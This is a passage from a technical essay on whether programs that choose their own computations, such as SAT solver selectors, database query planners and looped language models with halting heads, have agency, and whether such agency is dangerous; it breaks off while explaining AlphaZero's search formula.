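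In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it 70% of the time. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. After this change, going right finds the cheese 30% of the time, and the mouse switches to going left.

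Further interventions show what the mouse wants. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it has no reason to adapt to anything. Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under strong assumptions, such as that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can make them aware of every change.

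### Testing a choice of method

The part of the world that changes in this test can be a program's own computation. Suppose that a question-answering tool has time to run only one of two methods before it replies. Method A gives the right answer 90% of the time and method B 60%. Engineers train a small network to pick the method, rewarding it for right answers, and then freeze its weights. The network has learned to pick A. The test goes like this:

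1. Change what the choice leads to. The engineers alter the methods so that A is right 60% of the time and B 90%.
2. Watch the frozen network. It still picks A, and the tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. By this test, the network isn't an agent.
3. Include the training process. The engineers train the network again with the altered methods, and it learns to pick B. The network and its training process, taken together, do adapt.
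4. Find the goal. If the engineers give the same reward for right and wrong answers, training no longer responds to which method is more accurate. Accuracy mattered only as a means to reward.
5. Check that the choice matters because of its effects. If a coin toss determines the method, whatever the network picks, training has no reason to respond to the change.

So the trained network passes the test only when its training is counted as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, and about thermostats. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the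 process that creates them.

Another tool might pass without retraining. Suppose it tries both methods on 20 practice questions with known answers, then uses whichever did better. Before the change, method A gets about 18 right and method B about 12. Afterwards the numbers are reversed, so the tool usually switches to B. A language model with frozen weights might also switch if someone writes in its prompt that method A has become unreliable. Kenton and colleagues mention that it is easy to tell people about a change in plain language, and the same is true of many current language models.

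The rule "try both and use the better one" never changed, and a skeptic could object on that ground. But we could describe any adaptive program as a fixed rule that maps everything it has seen to its next step. Whether the program's policy changed depends on whether we count the practice questions as part of the run or as earlier experience. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on such modeling choices.

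They show this with a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic's advice. The system can also be modeled as a single agent that changes its surroundings to get reward. Both models are accurate, but one that treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings.

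### Five questions

The definitions disagree partly because they measure different properties. We can learn more about a tool by asking about each property separately.

**How many computations can the program choose from, and is the set open-ended?** If a program has two options, its designers can check both in advance, but nobody can list in advance all the options of a program that can write and run new code.

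A program can look up which computation to run, or it can choose by predicting what each computation would achieve. Prediction lets it respond to situations its designers never considered, and only a program that chooses this way clearly has internal agency.

Systems differ in how far ahead they plan. A one-step policy selects the next computation based only on whether it will help the answer. A longer plan can include steps that are useful only because they make later steps possible.

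**Does anything persist between runs?** A program that starts afresh with every question can't prepare for the next one. We have to check the whole system for persistence, not just the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how, in many agents built on language models, ordinary software around the model stores the memory and applies the rules for retrying and stopping. Such a system may keep a lot between runs even if the model keeps nothing. If the surrounding software determines when to stop, the model isn't making that choice.

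A program's objective may be about its answer, such as finding the shortest route on a map, or about the state of the world, such as getting the driver home early.

The table applies these questions to six examples, from simple to complex.

| System | Menu | How it chooses | How far ahead | What persists | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius | One calculation | No choice | Not at all | Nothing | None of its own |
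| An "if" statement that picks a sorting method by the length of the list | Two methods | Looked up | Not at all | Nothing | None of its own; the programmer wants a sorted list |
| A thermostat | Heat on or off | Looked up | Not at all | The temperature setting | The world: a warm room |
| An attention layer in a trained network | A weight for each part of the input | A trained formula | Not at all | Its trained weights, which stay the same | The answer: less error in training |
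| A chess engine that manages its clock | Many lines of play, and when to stop | Fixed rules that respond to the search so far | Often to the end of the game | Usually little after the game | The answer: a good move |
| A program that plans its own research | Open, if it can write code | Predicts what each line of work would yield | Hours or days | Notes, code and earlier results | Either |

Adding the answers into a single score wouldn't make sense. The thermostat has an objective about the world but no internal agency, because its only choice is whether to run a heater. It is harmless because the answers to the other questions are so low.

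The attention layer is a borderline case. An ordinary one always processes every part of the input, so its weights don't change which computations run. Networks that skip parts of the input or stop early on easy inputs come closer to choosing what to compute.

The chess engine makes real choices about its own work. It may search longer when its preferred move keeps changing, which leaves less time for later moves. But programmers can write most of its rules for managing time beforehand, without predicting what a particular search will find. Database programs that choose how to carry out a query, and solvers that choose among several algorithms, are somewhere between the "if" statement and the research program. The research program can drop one line of work because another looks more promising, or spend a day building software that it will need only later. It is hard to deny that such a program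 has internal agency, even if its only output is a written answer.

### Answers and the world

An objective is about the answer if the question, the data and the answer completely determine the score, and about the world if anything else can change it. For example, a route's length on a stored map stays the same even if the real road floods. The driver's arrival time also depends on what happens on the road, so a system that tries to get the driver home early could in principle do better by changing the traffic lights.

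Rewarding accuracy can produce an objective about events in the world, not just about the answer. For example, a forecast of next month's wheat price is scored against the actual price, whereas a proof's validity doesn't depend on later events. A program that tried to maximize its forecasting score would benefit from any influence it had over the price.

Even a score that the computer calculates by itself can depend on the world, so we also have to ask where the scoring rule came from. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that might learn to push people toward extreme opinions because this makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's mind. But engineers often build such models from records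 of people's reactions to past recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would be different, and training would produce different recommendations. By the adaptation test, the system could still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

The theory of metareasoning doesn't require an objective about the world. The computations can improve a decision that is only about which answer to give. A mathematics program could therefore have a great deal of internal agency without having an objective about the world. It could choose from an enormous menu of computations, predict the results of each line of work and plan days ahead, while its score depended only on whether the proof was valid.

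### What "unavoidable" can mean

The third premise is true by definition if agency means control in Demski's sense, because every program that uses its results so far to choose the next evaluation is a controller. It is also almost always true if the adaptation test includes the people or training process that made the program, since competent designers would have built it differently for different conditions. Well-designed search programs usually count as agents under Dennett's definition too, because we can predict what they do by assuming that they are trying to find a good answer quickly.

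The premise is false for many tools if the adaptation test applies only to the finished program, because a fixed rule for choosing computations stays the same when the computations change. Bennett's condition excludes programs whose choices all come from one simple mechanism. The calculation by Orseau and colleagues favors the device explanation when a short rule predicts the choices better than any goal does. A definition that required an objective about the world would exclude still more tools, including some that plan their own work in detail. Filan's approach can't settle the question in general until somebody finds the definition he is looking for.

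In the broad sense, agency is probably unavoidable in capable tools for many hard problems, where a program can't check everything. But even the harmless rule that halves an interval has this kind of agency. The danger is more plausible with agency in the narrower senses, but developers can avoid it by freezing the rule after training, keeping the menu short or erasing the memory after each question. How much these measures reduce the quality of the answers has to be measured, and will differ from task to task.

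The argument fails if "agency" has the broad meaning in the third premise and a narrow one in the fifth, which is that internal agency is dangerous. To avoid this, its defenders have to say which of the five properties competition will increase, and by how much. The theory gives reasons to expect larger menus, more prediction and longer plans, at least where the computations are slow enough for the extra planning to be worthwhile. Keeping information from earlier runs should often help too. But the theory gives no reason to expect objectives about the world, so defenders need a separate argument for those, or an argument that the other four properties are dangerous without them.

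## Solvers and databases that choose their own algorithms

Programs that choose their own computations by predicting the results have been in use since the 1970s. Most large databases contain one, and companies have spent decades competing to make them faster. Yet people treat them as tools. They are good evidence that internal agency is useful, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that it is dangerous.

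### Choosing a solver for each problem

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice formulated the problem of algorithm selection in five parts: a set of problems, measurable features of each problem, a set of algorithms, a performance measure such as running time, and a selection map from features to algorithms. The designer wants the map S that makes p(S(f(x)), x) as good as possible on average, where f(x) is the list of features of problem x and p(a, x) is the performance of algorithm a on x. Two problems with the same features always get the same algorithm, so the features have to distinguish problems that need different algorithms. They also have to be quick to compute, or measuring them takes more time than it saves.

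The best-known application is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false and determines whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Engineers translate scheduling problems and checks on chip designs into such formulas. With 300 variables there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so solvers can't try them all. Different solvers do well on different formulas. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) compared seven solvers on formulas that at least one of them could solve within 20 minutes. A solver called Eureka solved 84% of the industrial formulas and 40% of the randomly generated ones, while another, Kcnfs06, solved 13% of the industrial formulas and 81% of the random ones.

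People usually used whichever solver did best on average, which left many problems unsolved that another solver could have handled. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of the formulas. Choosing the right solver for each formula would have solved 92%.

SATzilla tries to close this gap. Its builders first ran every solver on a large collection of old competition formulas and fitted, for each solver, an equation that predicts its running time from 48 features. When a new formula arrives, SATzilla usually works like this:

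1. It runs two solvers for a few seconds each. The first of them solved 43% of a mixed collection within five seconds, so many formulas never require a choice.
2. It computes the features, such as the number of variables and how far some very short trial searches get. This may take at most 60 seconds.
3. If it can't finish computing the features, it runs a backup solver that its builders picked in advance.
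4. Otherwise it predicts every solver's running time and runs the one with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

An early version took two second places and one third place in the 2003 SAT Competition. The 2007 version won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze by choosing among main solvers that other people had written.

The method for choosing a solver doesn't have to be sophisticated, though. In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, Nikolić (2011) replaced SATzilla's selection method with a nearest-neighbor method, which relies on how the solvers did on the most similar past formulas, and reported that this was simpler and more efficient. Xu and colleagues found that removing a solver from the portfolio can improve results, because the predictions are imperfect and the system might otherwise pick that solver by mistake.

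SATzilla chooses a main solver once per formula and then lets it run. Other researchers have built solvers that make choices during the search. Xu and colleagues mention a 2001 solver by Lagoudakis and Littman that used reinforcement learning to pick a new rule at every branching point.

### How a database plans a query

A relational database stores its data in tables. Someone who wants information from it describes the rows they want, without saying how to find them, and a part of the database called the query planner (or query optimizer) works out a method. In 1979 Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues described the planner of System R, an experimental IBM database, in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System*. It considers many possible plans, predicts the cost of each and runs the cheapest. The cost is

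pages read from disk + W × rows retrieved,

where W is an adjustable weight for processor time.

To use this formula, the planner has to estimate how many rows each step will produce. It assumes that values are evenly spread, so if customers live in 50 cities, a condition on the city keeps one customer in 50. It also assumes that conditions are independent. Where it has no statistics, it uses a fixed guess, such as one row in ten for "equals" and one in three for "greater than". The paper says of the one-in-three guess that "there is no significance to this number".

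Suppose a shop wants a list of all raincoats ordered by customers in Bergen. It has 100,000 customers in 50 cities, 10,000 products of 100 types, and a million orders, each for one product. The planner estimates that 2,000 of the customers are in Bergen and 100 of the products are raincoats. It also estimates that 2% of the orders come from Bergen and 1% are for raincoats. For simplicity, we measure the work by the number of rows the database has to read or look up.

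| Plan | Predicted cost | Cost if 15% of orders are for raincoats |
|---|---|---|
| Find the raincoats, then their orders, then look up each customer | 100 + 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,100 | 100 + 150,000 + 150,000 = 300,100 |
| Find the Bergen customers, then their orders, then look up each product | 2,000 + 20,000 + 20,000 = 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Pair every Bergen customer with every raincoat, then look for an order matching each pair | 2,000 + 100 + 200,000 = 202,100 | 202,100 |

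All three plans return the same list. The planner would run the first, which is the right choice if its estimates are accurate. But if raincoats make up 15% of all orders, the first plan takes about seven times as much work as the second.

System R put off combining tables that had no column in common, so it would never generate the third plan. It needed shortcuts like this because eight tables can be combined in 40,320 orders. It also built its plans from smaller sets of tables and kept only the best few ways of combining each set. Eight tables have only 256 subsets, which the planner could handle in a few seconds on a 1970s mainframe. Planning a query on two tables took about as much work as 5 to 20 retrievals from the database. This was worthwhile because many programs ran the same query repeatedly, and System R had to plan it only once.

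### When the predictions are wrong

In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015), Leis, Gubichev and colleagues tested these guesses by running 113 queries on a real database of films and comparing the predicted number of rows at each step with the true number. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, 16% of the predictions were off by a factor of ten or more after combining two tables, 32% after three, and 52% after four. The best of the commercial systems wasn't much better, and errors of a factor of 1,000 were routine. The main reason is that values in real data aren't independent. For example, actors born in Paris appear in more French films than chance would predict.

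Then they gave PostgreSQL the true numbers and let it plan again. With the wrong numbers, most queries had taken at most twice as long, but about one in twenty had taken more than 100 times as long. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019) found that just 20 badly planned queries doubled the running time of the whole set.

In many of the worst cases, PostgreSQL had expected very few rows and so chose a nested loop, which compares every row on one side with every row on the other and is very slow for thousands of rows. When Leis and colleagues prohibited nested loops without an index, every query finished in a reasonable time and none became slower. They also let the database resize one of its data structures while a query was running, based on the rows it actually found. After these two changes, fewer than 4% of the queries were more than twice as slow as with the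 true row counts. That share went back up to 40% when they gave the database more indexes, which allow more kinds of plan.

The argument that choosing computations gives better results needs a qualification, because a program that picks whatever looks best will often pick the option whose work it has underestimated most. Having more options makes this more likely, and learning from experience can make it worse. IBM's LEO project recorded the true row counts of plans that had already run. As Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) recount in *Still Asking*, plans that had never run then looked better by comparison because the planner still underestimated the work they required, and it could switch to them for that reason alone. Database researchers call this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance".

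System R fixes its whole plan before it reads any rows. Some newer databases can reorder certain steps while a query runs, based on what they have found so far, and this is increasingly common. That fits the argument's second premise, that the value of a computation depends on what the system learns during the run.

### Planners that learn

*Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) adds a neural network to an existing query planner instead of replacing the planner. The network can switch off some of the planner's methods for a particular query. No single setting is right for every query. Prohibiting nested loops, for instance, made one test query three times faster and another almost 50 times slower. For each query, the planner makes a plan under each of 48 settings, the network predicts how long each plan will take, and the database runs the one with the shortest predicted time. Bao then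 records how long that plan actually took.

After every 100 queries, Bao retrains the network on a random sample of its last 2,000 records. The random sampling slightly changes the network's predictions, so Bao sometimes tries a plan it would not otherwise have chosen. This is a bandit problem in which every trial uses real computing time. On one set of queries about films, Bao reduced the bill for a rented machine from $4.60 to $2.20 and the time from over six hours to just over three, including training. The saving was only about 20% compared with a commercial planner.

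Microsoft put a related system into production, described in *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022). Leis and colleagues write that the company later reported limited gains and that learned planners are still not widely used. Customers rarely notice when a query gets faster but complain quickly when one gets slower, so a planner that is better on average can still be unacceptable. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) likewise found that companies favor stability and predictability, and that most modern databases still build on designs like System R's. Commercial pressure has kept planners in every major database for decades, but it has not pushed them steadily toward more internal agency.

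### Why these systems are harmless

If choosing computations by their predicted results were dangerous in itself, databases should have shown some sign of it by now, and they haven't. This makes the plain version of the fifth premise, that any internal agency brings the dangers of agency, very hard to defend. Some proposals for safe AI rely on precedents of this kind, but a precedent only applies to systems that are similar in the ways that matter. Query planners and SATzilla do predict the results of their choices, so their safety must come from something other than a lack of prediction.

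The most important reason is probably that these systems can only choose from a fixed list. Every plan that a query planner considers should return the same rows, and every complete solver in SATzilla's portfolio should give the same verdict on a formula. A bad choice wastes time, sometimes a great deal of it, but no option on the list does a different job. Marcus and colleagues kept Bao's list short partly because they couldn't get the training to work when they let it combine pieces of plans from different settings.

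The objective is also fixed. System R minimizes a formula that it calculates from stored statistics. Bao minimizes a quantity that its users choose, usually measured running time, which depends on the machine and on whatever else is running there. Bao's objective is therefore about the world, in the sense that things other than the question, the data and the answer can change its score. In principle, shutting down other people's programs would improve that score, but Bao doesn't do this because none of its 48 settings shuts down programs.

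These systems carry little over from one query to the next. System R keeps statistics about its tables, and SATzilla's equations stay the same after training. Bao keeps its 2,000 records, and its choices also affect which data stay in fast memory for the next query. Marcus and colleagues acknowledge this effect but treat each query as a separate problem, so Bao ignores any benefit to later queries from the data a plan leaves in memory. A planner that considered later queries might choose a slower plan because it loads an index they will need. Nobody would object to this, but the planner would then be preparing for future queries as well as answering the current one.

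Several recent systems use language models for the same jobs, and most leave these limits in place. *Training-Free Query Optimization via LLM-Based Plan Similarity* (2025) uses a language model to compare plans, then picks from the planner's existing settings. *SEMA-SQL* (2026) plans queries in which some steps are themselves calls to a language model. It moves those slow steps to where they have the fewest rows to process, and checks that the new plan is equivalent to the old one. *Making Databases Faster with LLM Evolutionary Sampling* (2026) gives the model somewhat more choice. OpenAI's GPT-5 reads a plan, estimates the row counts from what the data mean, and writes changes to the plan. A model with information about Bergen's weather could plausibly correct the raincoat estimate, which System R could not do. But the changes mostly affect the order in which the database combines its tables,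 and they are supposed to leave the answer unchanged.

The choice of algorithms widens much further when language models write the solver. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), they invent new search rules for a solver that researchers had split into modules for this purpose. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents rewrite entire solvers, each with tens of thousands of lines of code. One agent plans a change, another writes it, and a cluster of 800 processors tests the result on problems from the 2024 SAT Competition. The agents also keep and revise written rules, including lists of past mistakes and successful strategies. After 70 rounds, their best solver solved 347 of the 2025 competition's problems, which the agents had never seen, compared with 334 for that year's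 winner.

These agents have an open menu and a memory that lasts from one round to the next, so the only one of the three limits that remains is their fixed objective, a speed score on a set of test problems. The researchers also surrounded the agents with checks, including automatic tests that caught 11 versions that crashed, four that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine that had become much slower. Agents that started without any human-written rules did consistently worse. The solver that came out of this work is an ordinary program again, with fixed code and a closed menu. The long safety record of SAT solvers is a good reason to trust it as a tool, but very weak evidence about the agents that wrote it.

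## Neural networks that decide how much to compute

A query planner chooses once per query, among methods that people wrote. Many neural networks make much smaller choices far more often: which parts of the input to use, which of their own weights to apply, and when to stop. Conditional computation is the general name for designs in which the input determines which parts of a network run, or how many times. These choices involve only a low degree of internal agency, because a trained formula makes them without planning ahead. But they are a good test of the argument's first premise, that computations differ in value, because a language model can make such a choice for every token and researchers can measure how much each one helped.

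### Choosing inputs and experts

Most language models are transformers, networks built from attention layers and ordinary processing layers. In an attention layer, each token gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. For the word "it", most of the weight might go to the noun it refers to. Concentrating the weight this way saves no work, because the layer still compares the query with every key.

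A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by replacing a processing layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and running only those that a router scores highest for each token. With 64 experts and two per token, each token uses about 3% of the expert weights. The number of experts per token is fixed, so the router chooses only which ones run. Many of the largest language models now use this design.

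Early exit also lets the amount of work vary. The network makes a provisional prediction partway through its layers and skips the rest if the prediction's confidence is high enough. In a design called Mixture-of-Depths, a layer processes a fixed number of tokens while the others skip it, so the work varies from token to token but the total stays fixed.

### Graves's halting unit

The best-known early method for learning when to stop comes from Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network applies the same weights again and again, and carries its state from one step to the next. It normally takes one step for each item of input. Graves let it take several, and added a halting unit that reads the state after each step and outputs a number between 0 and 1. For each item, the method works like this:

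1. The network runs a step, which produces a new state, an answer and a halting value h.
2. It adds h to a running total. If the total is still below 0.99, it runs another step.
3. If the total has reached 0.99, the network stops. Call this step N. Its weight is the remainder R, which is 1 minus all the earlier halting values.
4. The output is the average of the N answers, with each earlier answer weighted by its halting value and the last one by R. The network averages its states in the same way.

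Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The total passes 0.99 at the third step, so the remainder is 0.3 and the three answers have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

To discourage unnecessary steps, Graves added a ponder cost of N + R, which is 3.3 in this example. Training minimizes

error + τ(N + R),

where τ is a time penalty that the designer sets. Because N is a whole number and changes in jumps, training can't adjust it smoothly. It treats N as fixed and reduces R instead, by raising the earlier halting values. Eventually the total reaches 0.99 one step sooner.

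A seemingly simpler method is to treat the halting values as probabilities and penalize the expected number of steps. Graves reports that networks trained this way learned to take extra steps without raising the penalty much. They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero and stopped some steps later. The expected number of steps was low because almost all the probability was on the first step. The last answer had very little weight in the average, but the networks made its numbers so large that it dominated anyway.

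The method worked very well on parity, where the network receives 64 numbers at once and must output whether the number of ones is odd. A small network without extra steps was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a time penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. On text from Wikipedia, which the network predicted one character at a time, the gains were small, though the network took more steps where the next character was harder to predict, such as at the spaces between words. Results also depended heavily on τ, and Graves had no good way to choose it except by trying many values.

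### Scoring every step

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Their halting unit outputs λₙ, the probability of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then

pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁),

and the loss is

Σ pₙLₙ + β KL(p ‖ g).

Here Lₙ is the error of the answer after step n. The second term measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior distribution g, which the designer picks to suggest a typical number of steps, and β sets the weight of this term.

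Graves's method averages the answers and then measures the error, whereas PonderNet measures the error of each answer and then averages the errors. Suppose the right answer is 10, and the network answers 8 after one step and 12 after two, with equal weights. The average answer is 10, so the error is zero under Graves's method, while the average error under PonderNet is 2. A network trained with Graves's method can therefore do well without a good answer at any single step, which becomes a problem if someone wants to stop it early.

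On parity, PonderNet was more accurate than Graves's method and used fewer steps. After training on inputs with up to 48 relevant numbers, it was also almost perfect on harder inputs with 49 to 96, where Graves's method did no better than chance. It used about five steps on these, compared with about three on ordinary ones. The prior was easier to set than τ. With a prior of ten steps, the network still used about three, and training failed only with a prior of about one.

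### Looped language models

Both methods are now mostly of historical interest, but the idea has returned in looped language models, which run the same block of transformer layers several times on each token. This gives the model more depth without more weights. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and a model with 24 different layers, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped model was worse at predicting text but scored higher on mathematical word problems, 34.3 against 29.3.

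Ouro, a family of models released in 2025, runs all its layers up to four times. A halting head, which is a small trained layer, gives the probability of stopping after each loop. Ouro's loss is similar to PonderNet's, with a prior that gives every depth equal probability. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes a second stage of training, which freezes the rest of the model and tunes the head according to how much each further loop improves the prediction. This is close to teaching the head the value of computation for individual tokens.

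Developers usually report the savings from halting heads as an average number of loops per token. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) tested whether the computer actually saves that much computation. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion weights, with at most eight loops. Some heads learned from a "mixture" loss, which, like Graves's, scores only an average over the loops. Others learned from PonderNet's loss. For comparison, they also trained models of the same sizes without a head, on randomly varying numbers of loops, and then ran them for a fixed number.

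The table gives results for the models with 370 million weights. The lead is a model's advantage over the model without a head, in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The smallest and largest models in the study differed by about 0.24 bits per byte.

| Loss | Loops the head predicted | Loops a token ran | Loops a batch of 32 ran | Lead at the token's average | Lead at the batch's cost |
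|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 | 0.0063 | Not measured |
| PonderNet's, with a strong prior | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 | 0.0219 | 0.0010 |

The heads trained on mixtures saved almost no computation because the usual rule runs a token until its stopping probabilities add up to 90%, which can take many more loops than the average. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a token that has a 33% chance of stopping after the first loop and an 18% chance of stopping after the eighth. The average is 3.7 loops, but the probabilities add up to only 82% after seven, so the token runs all eight. With a threshold of 50%, tokens ran about three loops, but the model was 0.17 bits per byte worse than the one without a head at the same depth, because training had scored only the average over all loops.

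PonderNet's loss fixed this only when the prior had a large weight. Otherwise, training mostly improved the loops that the head already favored, and tokens still stopped late. With the strong prior and a threshold of 30%, tokens stopped after an average of 2.83 loops, and the model had a clear lead. But each batch of 32 tokens had to run until its last token stopped, which took an average of 4.40 loops. A model without a head was almost as good when it ran 4.40 loops for every token. In timing tests, early stopping made the model 1.6 times as fast as running all eight loops. Running the same weights at a fixed depth equal to the tokens' average would have made it about 2.3 times as fast. Even with one sequence at a time, which removes the wait, the model with the head did no better than one trained to run about three loops every time.

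### Why batches and caches favor uniform work

To produce a token, a chip has to load the model's weights from memory, which often takes much longer than the arithmetic. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) explains that servers therefore process many sequences together, loading each weight once for the whole batch. If five of 32 tokens stop early, the chip still has to load every weight for the other 27. Removing the five saves arithmetic but hardly any time, unless the batch is large enough for arithmetic to be the bottleneck.

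When a token stops early, a token from another sequence can take its place in the batch. A token on its first loop can share a batch with one on its third because both need the same weights. In an ordinary transformer, the fifth and twentieth layers have different weights, so early exit can't refill a batch this way. On the smaller Ouro model, which has 1.4 billion weights, refilling the batch gave 1.32 to 1.53 times the output of running four loops for every token. This was almost all of the speedup that early stopping could have provided. It required careful engineering, including a change that gives the scheduler one loop's notice of which tokens will stop. The comparison also favored the method, since a server could simply run fewer loops for every token.

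The other obstacle is the cache, where a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. In Ouro, every loop has its own keys and values. If a token stops after two loops, it has none for the third and fourth, but later tokens that run four loops need them. Ouro's released code avoids this gap by running all four loops for every token and then using the answer from the loop where the head would have stopped, so it saves no computation.

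In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) filled the gaps by reusing the keys and values from a token's last loop. This worked on Ouro without retraining and saved up to 30% of the computation and cache memory while performing about as well as at full depth. On six benchmarks in math, science and programming, the larger reasoning version of Ouro averaged 62.3% with 2.83 loops per generated token and 62.1% with four.

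However, using three loops for every token scored 61.8%, so most of this saving came from dropping a fourth loop that hardly helped. Choosing the number of loops for each token made much more difference at lower depths, where an average of 2.24 loops scored 58.4% and exactly two loops for every token scored 48.9%.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mishra and colleagues measured accuracy, arithmetic and memory, and the savings they found hold for a phone that serves one person. Their software also ran faster than full depth with up to eight sequences at once but, as Wu and colleagues point out, slower with 32. In one run with 32 sequences, it made 823 passes through the block of layers, while full depth would have taken 1,020 and an ideal scheduler about 574. Each small pass also takes time to launch.

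Mishra and colleagues also found that the number of loops Ouro uses varies less from token to token than its design suggests. At the thresholds they used, most tokens stopped after two or three loops, usually the same number as the token before. They attribute this to the prior, which pushes every token separately toward the same distribution of loop counts. When they trained models with a prior on the average over all tokens instead, neighboring tokens differed by two or more loops 19% of the time, up from 0.2%, and commas and spaces tended to stop early. They tested this only on models with 160 million weights.

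Another approach varies the depth only where batches can easily handle it. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one depth for reading the prompt and another for writing the answer. With 16 loops for nearly all of the prompt and 32 for the answer, a looped model called Huginn handled 19% more requests than the fastest uniform setting of similar accuracy. For another model, four loops throughout was the fastest acceptable setting. When requests pile up, the serving software can also reduce the prompt's depth, based on the length of the wait and not on how hard the text is.

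### What one more loop is worth

In Ouro, some loops clearly help a given token much more than others. Wu and colleagues set its larger model to stop very early and compared the loops the head used with those it skipped. For tokens that stopped after three loops, the third loop had made the correct token almost five times as probable (geometric average), while a fourth would have made it only about 5% more probable. Assigning the same average number of loops without regard to the token made predictions worse by 0.30 bits per byte, more than the gap between the smallest and largest models in their own study.

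In the models they trained themselves, the differences were much smaller. Shuffling the chosen depths among the tokens made a 140-million-weight model only 0.008 worse. A model trained to run three loops was about 0.02 worse than one trained to run eight, so even a perfect head could not have helped much. How much loops differ in value therefore depends heavily on how a model was trained.

Heads can also give more loops to tokens that are hard to predict than to tokens that would benefit more. In the 370-million-weight model, the fifth of tokens that were hardest to predict got the most loops, 3.21 on average, though going from one loop to eight improved their predictions only slightly. The middle fifth got 3.06 loops, and their predictions improved three times as much. Some tokens, such as a stranger's name, are hard to predict however much computation a network uses. Under the theory of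 metareasoning, the model should stop early on these tokens, just as it does on easy ones.

Deciding well when to stop doesn't always require a learned head, either. Popescu and colleagues trained small looped models on arithmetic, scoring every loop's answer with fixed weights. Simple rules applied after training, such as stopping once the model was confident enough, often matched or beat learned heads. They think this is because a learned head both picks the loop to stop at and determines how much each loop's answer counts during training, and these two jobs interfere with each other. On Ouro, the trained head was competitive with the simple rules but not always better.

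The first premise is therefore true for tokens, at least in some models, but that doesn't guarantee that choosing how much to compute will help. The theory of metareasoning assumed that each computation uses a fixed amount of resources, but in an ordinary batch, running another loop for one token takes almost no extra time or memory if another token needs that loop anyway. It is then often best to run the loop, even if it will help very little. Developers gain from variable depth only when skipping work saves time or memory, as it can with one user or with a scheduler that refills the batch.

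Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of this trouble because every token gets the same amount of work. The tokens can finish each layer together, and engineers know in advance how much arithmetic a pass will take. Every token also goes through every attention layer, so no keys or values are missing from the cache. The main remaining problem is that the router may send too many tokens to the same expert, which designers reduce by training it to spread them out. These advantages are probably why expert routing became common in large models while variable depth is still mostly a research topic. A language model can still put more work into a hard question by writing more tokens before it answers. Servers handle this easily because each token takes the same work and a new request can join the batch whenever another one finishes.

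## Networks that learn to search

A network that sets how many loops to run on a token controls only how much computation it does, while a program that searches also controls which possibilities it examines. Programmers usually write the rules for choosing those possibilities, as they did for chess engines and query planners. In learned search, the network instead learns during training how to generate and compare candidate solutions, and the programmers may not know that it does this.

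### Hand-written search with learned guidance

AlphaZero combines a hand-written search with a trained network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, had it learn chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, by playing against itself. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The program then runs many simulations. Each one follows a path of moves to a new position, which the network evaluates. At every step along the path, the program takes the move with the highest

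Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that tried this move, P is the network's probability for the move, and n is the number of simulations that have tried it. N is the total number of simulations across all moves in the position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose that a position has three legal moves, c is 1, and the program has run 100 simulations.

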